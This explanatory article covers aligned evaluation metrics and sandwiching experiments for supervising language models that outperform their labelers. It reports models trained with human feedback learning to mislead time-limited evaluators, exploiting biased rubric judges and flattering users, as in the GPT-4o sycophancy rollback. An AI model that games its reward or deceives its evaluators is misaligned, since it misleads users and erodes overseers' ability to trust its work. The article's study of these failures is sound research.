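# Aligned evaluation metrics: using expert judgment as ground truth when training models to exceed their labelers

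## Training a model past its labelers, and the metric this requires

In AI research, an aligned metric scores a model on tasks where the people training it cannot reliably judge its work. The score is based on the judgments of people better able to assess the work, or on some other source of truth, and researchers do not use it in training. The idea comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at a task.

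Suppose a company trains a language model to answer questions about long documents, such as a 60-page bridge inspection report. The model reads the whole report, but the people who rate its answers see only a paragraph or two for each question. A user asks whether the bridge can carry trucks, and the model says yes. The rater approves the answer after seeing a passage from page 4 where the inspectors allow trucks. On page 51 the inspectors withdraw that permission, so anyone who had read the whole report would mark the answer wrong. Over several hundred such questions, the raters might approve 90% of the answers, while people who read the full documents might approve 60%. The company needs the second figure to know how good its model is.

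The raters here are *labelers*, the people (or weaker models standing in for them) whose demonstrations or ratings train the model. The full readers are *experts*, people with the knowledge, time or information to judge the task well. Experts evaluate the model but take no part in training it. They need no formal qualification, and in this case having read page 51 is enough.

### How labelers train a model

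Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the steps that then turn it into an assistant, a recipe OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT. Labelers write good answers to a range of prompts, called demonstrations, and developers train the model to predict them word by word. Labelers then provide ratings by picking the better of two answers the model has written to the same prompt. Developers use a large collection of these ratings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers labelers will prefer. If the reward model gives answers a and b the scores r(a) and r(b), the predicted probability that a labeler prefers a is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for a gives about 88%.

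Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, finishes the job. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For prompts x and answers y, the algorithm maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and answers, π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, KL measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Nothing in this expression refers to whether y is correct. The labelers' preferences enter through r, and a fact on page 51 has no direct way in.

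Labs now also train with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a math problem or runs the model's code. When no program can check the answer, they still rely on preferences, and Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective".

All of this is the training signal, and it changes the model. An evaluation metric only measures the model. Researchers freeze the model, collect its answers to fresh questions and score them. Fresh questions alone are not enough, because if labelers with the same snippets score the answers, they will miss the page 4 mistake as easily as labelers did during training. The metric has to differ from the training signal in who judges the answers or in what the judges can see.

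In a real project similar to the bridge case, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole books, mostly novels of more than 100,000 words (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). Each label would have cost over 50 times as much if labelers had to read the entire book, so the researchers cut each book into chunks. The model summarized the chunks, then summarized those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers judged one summary at a time, comparing it only with the text that the model had received for that step.

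For the final test, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 and had two people read each one in full, write a summary, and rate the model's summaries from 1 to 7. These readers rated the whole-book summaries significantly lower than labelers had rated any of the separate pieces. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries earned a 6, but on average the model stayed well behind the human writers. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. They also describe an error in summarizing a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model, which saw only the passage, reported a proposal of marriage. A labeler who saw only the passage would have had little reason to object.

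The full readers came from the same pool of workers as the labelers, so the two groups differed only in how much time they spent with the book. Two readers of the same book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better, which is good but still leaves some noise in the metric.

### Cotra's proposal

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers look for a model that has the potential to outdo some group of people at a useful task, and then work out how those people could train it to do so. Cotra called these models narrowly superhuman, meaning better than some people at something rather than better than everyone at everything.

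Her main example was health advice. GPT-3 had processed so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could plausibly advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. By default it didn't, because it was trained to continue text, and a likely continuation of a health question on the internet is a reply from a random user. This left a gap between the advice the model could produce and the advice a person could get from it. The problem was how people who understand less about illness than the training data contains could close that gap, and how they would know when they had.

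Some superhuman programs can be trained without this difficulty. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, makes better moves than the best human players, probably including some that they could not recognize as good. Nobody has to recognize them, because a computer can determine the winner exactly from the rules. According to Cotra, this signal alone, with enough training, can bring out the program's full playing strength. Health advice has no such signal. Cotra called such tasks *fuzzy*, meaning that they lack clear evaluation criteria and no simple rule or program can score the output.

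*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a scale from crisp, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, to fuzzy, where reasonable experts may differ. It also distinguishes fuzziness from difficulty of supervision. Saying whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, since nobody can write down the exact criteria, but almost anyone can supervise it. A task is *hard to supervise* when human judgment of the output is systematically wrong. A lab can average away random mistakes by hiring more labelers, but this doesn't help when the labelers all make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that direct training on human feedback is not enough for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, because "human approval does not indicate correctness".

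The bridge question does not fit neatly into this scheme. It has a definite answer, so it is close to crisp for a full reader, but it is hard for the labelers to supervise, and only because of what they cannot see. This shows that whether a task is hard to supervise depends on who is supervising, and Cotra's experimental design relies on this difference.

### Sandwiching

The design is called *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, wrote it up as a protocol with three parties:

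- The labelers understand what the task is and want it done well, but they lack some skill or knowledge without which they can neither do it reliably nor check the model's work.
- The model has most or all of the skills that the task requires, but nobody can count on it to apply them.
- The experts can judge the work properly. They come in only at the end of each round, to evaluate how far the labelers succeeded.

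The labelers train or oversee the model using a *technique*, which is the method under test. It might be a debate between two copies of the model, or a way of splitting a question into parts that labelers can handle. The labelers may use any technique they like, but they can't get help from the experts or consult anything the experts have already written. In the health example, people without medical training would have to get sound advice from a model without asking a clinician or opening a medical journal. Cotra's other suggestions included a translation project where the labelers speak one of the two languages and have, at most, a dictionary for the other.

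For a company that wants a good product this year, having the available clinicians train the model is usually the right choice, and Cotra conceded that sandwiching makes the work much harder than commerce requires. She favored it anyway because once a model outperforms every available expert, whoever supervises it will be in the labelers' position, with nobody more capable to check the result. Sandwiching lets researchers practice supervising from that position while experts can still catch the mistakes. Its value therefore depends on an assumption that no sandwiching experiment can fully test, namely that a technique that raises novices to the level of experts will still work when experts take the novices' place.

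*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to people who want a website but cannot write a professional specification for one. The technique breaks the specification into a tree of small decisions and asks the user easy questions about them. The user picks or ranks options and may answer "don't know". The score is the share of requirements in a fixed target document that the model's specification satisfies, so the document takes the place of expert judgment. With GPT-5 writing the specification, the technique scored 0.67 over 37 test cases, against 0.50 for ordinary chat. In the main runs, one language model played the user and another did the grading, though both were checked against people. The score is a sound measure of how much of the target document the technique recovered, but weaker evidence that a real customer would be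 happy with the site.

The experts' advantage over the model in sandwiching has also shrunk since 2021, especially in medicine, Cotra's own example. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical tasks that OpenAI built and physicians scored. Answers written by doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. "Expert" therefore has to refer to skill at judging answers, which is what the protocol requires. Physicians can still qualify, since people can often recognize a good answer that they would not have produced.

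### The aligned metric, and what a low score means

Later in 2021, Daniel Ziegler, one of the researchers on the book-summary project, turned Cotra's proposal into a list of four requirements. The first is an aligned metric, which he defined as a metric, based on expert humans or some other source of ground truth, that researchers use to evaluate their models. The other three are a model that can outperform its labelers, headroom (a baseline that falls well short of what is possible on the aligned metric), and a natural plan for doing better.

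The ground truth does not have to come from experts. In a first trial of sandwiching, Bowman and colleagues used the stored answers to exam questions instead. But the metric must be independent of the training, and in practice that independence is a matter of degree. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to handle health conversations with 29 general criteria as the reward, then scored it on checklists that physicians had written for each conversation. They kept the two apart to avoid circular evaluation, but they had distilled the 29 criteria from physicians' checklists in the same collection, so the physicians' judgment had already influenced the training indirectly. A gain on new conversations from that collection therefore shows that the general criteria carry over, but not that people without medical knowledge could have supplied the training signal.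 The team also tested the model on a Chinese benchmark with separately written criteria, which is a more independent check.

A model that scores badly on a good aligned metric may be unable to do the task, or able to do it and not doing it. Bowman and colleagues offer a working test to distinguish these cases. They call a model *capable* of a task if a small-to-moderate intervention makes it perform well, such as fine-tuning (further training) on a moderate amount of high-quality task data, or a prompt with a few worked examples. An intervention of this size presumably could not teach the skill from nothing, so the model must already have had most of it. A model is *misaligned* on the task if it is capable in this sense but still performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task.

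A model can be "misaligned" in this sense without having a hostile aim, as an everyday example from Lambert shows. He gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model trained only to predict text, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly named George W. Bush but then kept going, with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which started from the same base model and went through the assistant training described above, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

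What a sandwiching experiment can show depends on whether the model is incapable or misaligned. If the model is incapable, better supervision won't raise its score much, so a technique that fails may still be a good one. If it is capable but misaligned, the labelers could recover the shortfall through better supervision. The line between the two is imprecise because "small-to-moderate" is not quantified, and enough fine-tuning data would teach the model a new skill. Drawing the line also requires high-quality task data, which the labelers in a sandwiching experiment are chosen to be unable to provide.

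## Why labelers' approval cannot show whether a technique worked

In the bridge example, the gap between the labelers' 90% approval and the full readers' 60% came from the labelers' error. For a single answer, the relation is

A = Q + E

where A is the labelers' approval, Q is the answer's true quality on the same scale, and E is the labelers' error. E is positive when they overrate the answer and negative when they underrate it. A lab that collects only ratings knows A and can't tell how much of it is Q.

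Labelers' errors usually vary from answer to answer. Given two equally good answers, labelers prefer the one they overrate more. Any procedure that selects for approval, whether reinforcement learning or keeping the highest-rated of several answers, therefore also selects for errors in an answer's favor. If labelers instead gave every answer the same two extra points, the best answer would still get the highest rating.

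Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of this effect for the simplest case, where quality and error are independent and each follows a bell curve. For every point of approval gained by selection, expected quality rises by

Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

where Var measures how much each quantity varies from answer to answer. The rest of the point is error. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, half of every gain in approval is false. Quality still goes up, though, so in this case approval exaggerates progress without reversing it.

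Quality can fall when the thing that wins approval also makes the answer worse. Suppose the model writes four answers to the question about trucks, and labelers who have seen only the passage from page 4 rate them from 1 to 10:

| Answer | Quality | Error | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the year the bridge opened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Says that trucks may be restricted and suggests asking the inspectors | 4 | 0 | 4 |
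| Says no, because page 51 withdraws the permission on page 4 | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| Says yes and quotes page 4 | 1 | +8 | 9 |

An answer picked at random has an average quality of 4 and an average approval of 5.25. If labelers see two random answers and keep the one they prefer, average quality rises to 4.5 and approval to 7.5, because the useless first answer always loses. With three to choose from, approval rises to 8.5 but quality drops to 3.25. With all four, they always choose the last answer, which has an approval of 9 and a quality of 1. Mild selection removes mistakes labelers can see, but stronger selection favors the answer whose mistake they can't see. Bowkis and colleagues expect that training AI research systems for human approval will similarly leave mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

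A technique works if it raises Q. Comparing approval before and after gives only the sum of the changes in Q and E, and a technique can raise or lower E. If it leads labelers to page 51, they will stop approving answers that rely on page 4, and approval will fall from 90% toward 60% even though the answers are no worse. A lab that judged the technique by approval would therefore abandon it just as it began to help.

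### Optimizing against a reward model

Reinforcement learning adds a second error to the labelers' own, because the model trains on a reward model's prediction of their approval. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how accurate that prediction remains as a model is optimized against it. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. Then they optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one.

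With both methods the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain is gone, and beyond it the answers are worse than the starting model's. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

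The earlier formula shows that independent bell-curve noise could not have caused the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

This experiment leaves out the labelers' own error. It treats the gold model as correct by definition, so the only gap is between the proxy and the gold model that supplied its labels. A lab can detect that kind of gap by having its labelers rate new answers, but if the labelers themselves are mistaken, their new ratings will repeat the mistake. Gao and colleagues name the omission of labeler error as the main limitation of their work.

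Their curve has reappeared in newer training methods, where a language model often grades each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then declined from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score dropped 22 points from its peak. If each judge's error had stayed constant, the two scores would have risen and fallen together, so at least one judge's error must have changed during training. The researchers examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and concluded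 that the change was mostly in that judge's error. Their remedy, leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, slowed the decline on science questions but did not stop it.

Collecting more labels also helps, but with limited returns. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that optimization could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain followed that law exactly, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The trend held even when a third of the labels were randomly reversed. The gold model again served as ground truth, so even this slow improvement assumes that the labelers are right on average.

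Training does not always exploit a flaw in the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's error into random noise and a bias that depends on the answer. They then deliberately added biases, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of eight runs, the biased score kept rising while the score without the bonus fell or leveled off. The model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on the health benchmark HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after the same training without the bonus. In the other two runs, the model never exploited the bias, probably because it rarely produced the rewarded behavior by chance.

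### Time-limited people as judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the outputs of models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained one small model to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, and another to write programs. For the passages, they tried two reward models. One was general, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. The other was specific to the task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, since people checking programs tended to write only two or three simple tests.

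Evaluators then judged the answers the models gave to 250 questions per task before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and ten student programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. People who had read the passages without a time limit determined which answers about them were correct, and a full set of tests determined which programs were correct.

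| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True correctness (Q) barely rose in any of the three, so nearly all of the gain in approval was E. On one programming problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program had passed 58.3% of the full set, but its code was easier to read, and evaluators could find the mistake. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved, and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

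This study became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but part of it has not held up. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reran the passage experiment with the general reward model and reported the results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The original code had cut the passages so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward model never saw the passage. When they gave full passages to both the reward model and a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance without declining, so the cuts explain much of the original result but perhaps not all of it. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific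 setting or the programming experiment, though they found that the code had also cut about a third of the programming prompts.

The original researchers replied that they hid the passage deliberately, since real labelers often lack the time to read long documents. The paper had not mentioned this. With that condition added, the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns models whose labelers can't see enough to judge, like the labelers in the bridge example.

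The rerun also supports using a separate metric, although that was not its purpose. The reward rose in both the flawed run and the repaired one, so a lab watching only the reward would have reported progress both times. Comparing the models' answers with the answer key showed that only one model had become better at answering questions.

Other results from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with Wen's. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested shopping assistants that could see a product's features while the customer saw only the price. After training for the customer's immediate satisfaction, an assistant built on Llama 3 8B claimed that a product had the desired feature in 84.5% of cases where it had no information about that feature, up from 20.9%. It made the same claim in 67.9% of cases where its information ruled the feature out, up from 11.8%. Asking labelers to check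 their own ratings more closely may not help much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the same problem in a released product, an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update on April 24, 2025. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model was flattering people, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. The testers had noticed something the ratings did not capture, but OpenAI had not turned their judgment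 into a score that could block a launch.

### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth had predicted this kind of failure in 2021, in the comments on Cotra's proposal. He argued that a project judged entirely by human feedback would be useless at best and possibly harmful, because it would produce work that looks good to people without being good. He also expected such projects to give the most impressive demonstrations and attract investors, who would also be swayed by work that looks good.

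Wentworth exempted sandwiching from this criticism and thought it the most promising idea in the proposal, provided that experts and their data stayed out of training altogether. But he gave an 80% chance that it could not be solved in a way that carries over between fields without major conceptual progress. He compared the labelers to a business owner who knows no law and hires a lawyer to write a contract. The lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. An owner who was also a legal expert would usually get a much better contract, and centuries of practice have not closed that gap.

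Cotra agreed that work that only looks good is a major danger, and she endorsed strictly excluding experts from training. But she disagreed that plain human feedback would yield the most impressive results, because machine learning researchers would be more impressed by novices who trained a model to an expert's standard. Wentworth answered that looking impressive is still much easier than solving a hard problem. Cotra thought the remaining question was how hard the problem is, and that it was too early to say because people had done so little work on it.

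A separate expert metric answers the measurement part of the objection. In the bridge example, full readers rate the quality of the answer that quotes page 4 as 1, however much the labelers like it. A technique that works by fooling labelers gets no credit, and an investor can ask for the expert score instead of a demonstration. The metric has no bearing on the 80%, because it can show that a technique failed but not which technique would work better.

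The metric also misses whatever the experts overlook. In Wentworth's example, a person asks an AI for a fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether someone could turn the design into a bomb. Physicists who grade the design on whether it produces power may not ask either. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Strong judges who graded answers against a rubric preferred the trained model, but strong judges without it preferred the model from before training, because the new answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubric mostly rewarded what an answer should include, so a better judge using the same rubric would not have noticed the loss. Experts can likewise share a mistake, and their scores are useful only if they are asked the right question.

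### When approval is enough

Wentworth's claim is too broad because labelers reliably recognize good work in some tasks. When labelers check a photograph for a bus, E is close to zero and approval is a fair measure of quality. When the goal is a logo that the customer likes, the customer's approval is the quality being measured. The repaired passage experiment is a less obvious case, because its reward model came from ordinary users' votes, not experts', and optimizing for it still raised accuracy by 23 points once everyone could see the passage.

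An aligned metric for such tasks costs more and adds little information. In *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the cheap one. A lab that only wants to know which of two models is better can use labelers' approval, even if labelers are often wrong, as long as their errors favor neither model.

A lab has to check a judge's accuracy on answers from the trained model, because training changes the errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared two training judges with a panel of three frontier models. On answers from the untrained model, the weaker judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and the stronger judge on 92%. They then trained one model with each judge and had the panel review the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With the stronger judge, the panel unanimously rejected between 15% and 21% of these, with no upward trend, and the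 training reward was a good guide to the panel's score. With the weaker judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% by the end of training.

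## Choosing a task and a source of ground truth

Measuring the labelers' error requires a judge who does not share it. In the bridge example, anyone with the full report and a free afternoon can be that judge. For a diagnosis, a proof or a computer program, the gold label (the answer that the metric treats as correct for one item) must come from another source. That source determines how much each label costs, what must be true for the label to be right, and how closely the labelers' position resembles that of people supervising a model that no human can match.

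### Domain experts against laypeople

The laypeople in Cotra's health example lack medical knowledge, and spending another hour on the model's answer won't give it to them. This design therefore comes closest, among those that rely on human judgment, to supervising a model that surpasses all experts. But it is slow, and specialists are wrong more often than one might expect.

Both problems appear in one of the five datasets that *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents for oversight experiments. The researchers took 319 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and had GPT-4 argue for an answer to each. Two clinicians per question gave their own answer and reviewed the model's argument. They could search the internet but could not see the answer key. The extended version of *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that clinicians spent a median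 of 29 minutes per question. With two clinicians per question, that comes to roughly 300 hours for the whole set.

Individual clinicians matched the key on only 51% to 59% of their questions, and on 97 questions neither clinician matched it. The key may have been wrong, both clinicians may have been wrong, or doctors trained in Britain may follow different standards from those of an American exam. The researchers could not tell which, so they set these questions aside. Their selection method probably brought in more questions with mistaken keys, because they chose the set so that GPT-4 had missed 80% of the questions according to the key. When the key is mistaken, a correct answer counts as a miss, which makes the question especially likely to be chosen.

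The clinicians could also see the model's argument while they answered, and what they knew about the model affected at least one of them. This clinician at first agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of questions. For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned the clinicians that the model did poorly on this set. This clinician's agreement with the model then fell to 58%, and their agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians showed no significant change. A lab can reduce these influences by having experts answer before they see the model's work and by telling them the same thing about every model.

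Some professions already produce expert judgments that a lab can use. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for students. Epoch AI suggests doing the same with law reviews, conference prizes and short-story contests.

### GPQA, and how a sandwich closes

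In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed for oversight experiments. Specialists wrote each question and explained its answer, and other specialists checked the question by trying to answer it. Skilled people from outside the field then tried to answer it with full access to the web. The specialists answered 65% correctly and the outsiders 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Random guessing among the four options would average 25%.

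Labs usually test models on the Diamond subset, which has 198 of these questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) says that the subset includes questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. This rule exaggerates the gap between the groups. Some of the non-experts who missed a question would get it right on another attempt, and some of the experts would miss it, so new groups would probably score closer together. The 65% and 34% figures are also for the full set, not Diamond. A lab that runs an experiment on Diamond should therefore test its own labelers.

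The model scores below are for Diamond. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra, and Vals AI measured the others.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% |
| Skilled non-experts with web access (full set) | 34% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 50.3% |
| Experts (full set) | 65% |
| o1 | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

GPT-3.5 was too weak to help an outsider, while o1, which OpenAI released about a year after GPQA appeared, outscored the specialists. Only models in between, such as GPT-4o, are suitable for a sandwiching experiment. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA on new models because the scores have saturated.

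The Diamond answer key can still score models that outperform the experts, but it can't measure much further improvement. Recchia and colleagues had 20 validators, most with a relevant doctorate, recheck the Diamond questions. They set aside seven, or 3.5%, because the validators disagreed with the question writers. GPT-6 Astra missed 3.7%. Nobody has shown that these are the same questions, but at this level a higher score could mean that a model gives the same wrong answers as the key.

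A lab can still run the experiment with GPT-4o or another model of that strength, but it would be studying a model far weaker than the ones people now have to supervise. For new benchmarks, Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of four features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and experts who outperform the model. Giving up easy grading means returning to fuzzy tasks. Once experts fall behind the model, a lab will increasingly need a source of ground truth that does not depend on them.

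### The same people with less time or text

A lab can limit the labelers' time or access to the text, as OpenAI did with its book summaries, instead of looking for a task where experts know more than the labelers. This needs no specialists, and the ground-truth labels are reliable as long as an ordinary careful reader can answer the questions.

Bowman and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but their labelers had five minutes per question. One of the five labelers got 89% right without help from the model, compared with 49% for the other four. The researchers left this person, who did better than the model, out of the results. A time limit evidently doesn't handicap everyone, so researchers should test each labeler without the model before the experiment starts.

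In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) hid the story from the judges, who had to choose an answer using only the models' arguments. A judge with the full text provided a reasonable upper bound. The researchers also gave a model the questions and answer options without the story. If the model does better than chance, it may have seen the dataset in training, in which case it isn't missing the text.

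This setup only weakly resembles supervising a superhuman model. These labelers know what they are missing and could fix it by reading the story. Someone supervising a model that is better than all experts could read everything the model has read and still not understand why its answer is wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped judges who could not read the story, but they warn that it may work differently on harder questions, questions that draw on much larger bodies of knowledge, and political or ethical questions.

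### Ziegler's worked example

Ziegler rated a project of this type against his four requirements. In the project, a model answers questions about documents that nearly fill its context (the amount of text it can process at once). Each labeler sees only about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. That would be less than 1% of a 60-page inspection report.

| Requirement | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
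| Aligned metric | 5/5 | People who see the whole document can decide whether an answer is right |
| Model that can outperform its labelers | 3/5 | Its advantage comes from an artificial limit on the labelers |
| Headroom | 2/5 | Simple baselines may already do nearly as well as possible |
| Natural plan | 4/5 | There is a reasonable first approach, though it may fail on the most interesting questions |

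The model got only a middling rating partly because good questions are hard to find. If one short passage answers the question, a labeler who sees it can supervise well. But if the answer requires combining several passages, the model may fail too, and the experiment then measures the model's limits instead of the quality of supervision.

Headroom is low because labelers can read a 200-token document in full and label it correctly. A model trained on those labels may answer questions about long documents just as well, which would leave little for a new technique to add. Ziegler also expected using a larger model to be among the best ways to raise the score, which suggests that much of the remaining shortfall would come from the model's lack of ability.

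The researcher William Saunders suggested the plan, which uses three models. The first learns to judge whether a passage supports an answer, a task labelers can supervise. The second searches the document for the quotation that the first is likely to rate as most convincing. The third picks the answer with the best evidence. On the question about trucks, the search might well return the permission on page 4, which convincingly supports "yes". Ziegler noted this weakness: a passage can mislead when taken out of context. He also worried about questions where a passage's relevance only becomes clear after several steps of reasoning.

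The metric rates high because the document contains everything needed to settle the question, so anyone who reads all of it can grade the answer easily. The same property keeps headroom low, because labelers can use short documents to train the model well without any new technique. Health advice has more headroom because there is no simple version of medicine that laypeople can judge reliably. Its metric is weaker, though, since grading requires clinicians, who match an answer key little more than half the time.

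This trade-off has exceptions. GPQA was easy to score and had plenty of headroom when it came out, but only because specialists had done the laborious work in advance, and the headroom did not last. For Ziegler's project, the balance has probably shifted further since 2021. Epoch AI reports that Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, a test of tracking information across a long text, where earlier models had stayed below 40%. Models now have less trouble combining passages, which would raise the project's rating for the model and lower its rating for headroom.

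### Existing answers

Exams and solved problems come with answers, so the ground-truth labels cost almost nothing. But the answer key has to be correct, the labelers must not be able to see it or look it up, and the model must not have memorized it. Bowman and colleagues took exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that runs from high school to professional level. They believed they were the first to give MMLU questions to people, and they found recurring formatting errors that the benchmark's maintainers then had to fix. Recchia and colleagues checked that the answers to their medical questions did not appear on the first page of Google results.

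Bowman and colleagues point out that a lab using stored answers instead of experts can see that a score went up, but will find it harder to tell how well the model would have done under careful expert supervision. An answer key also grades only the conclusion, so a flawed argument that reaches the right verdict gets full marks. In another part of *FindTheFlaws*, programmers reviewed GPT-4's arguments about whether 648 programs solved the problems they were written for. They found flaws in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict, one for each program. The share might be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to defend a particular verdict in some cases.

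In an experiment with stored answers, the labelers can know as little as laypeople facing a superhuman model. But humans have already settled the questions in such an experiment, and a technique may do worse on questions that nobody has settled.

### Errors planted or annotated in advance

When the task is to check work, a lab can use known errors as ground truth. Someone plants mistakes in an answer, or marks the ones already there, and researchers test whether labelers using the technique find them. Whoever plants a mistake knows where it is, so the label stays correct even if no expert could find the mistake.

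In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used planted bugs to train and test CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. Contractors then compared several critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. Among other ratings, they scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug. Raters who had the bug's description agreed with each other more than raters who did not.

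The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each critique, but CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that planted bugs are quite different from the mistakes models make on their own, so they also used bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and a labeler had caught. Raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural ones. A version of CriticGPT without the final system's search step missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did. On natural bugs, however, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's, which tests on planted bugs alone would not have shown.

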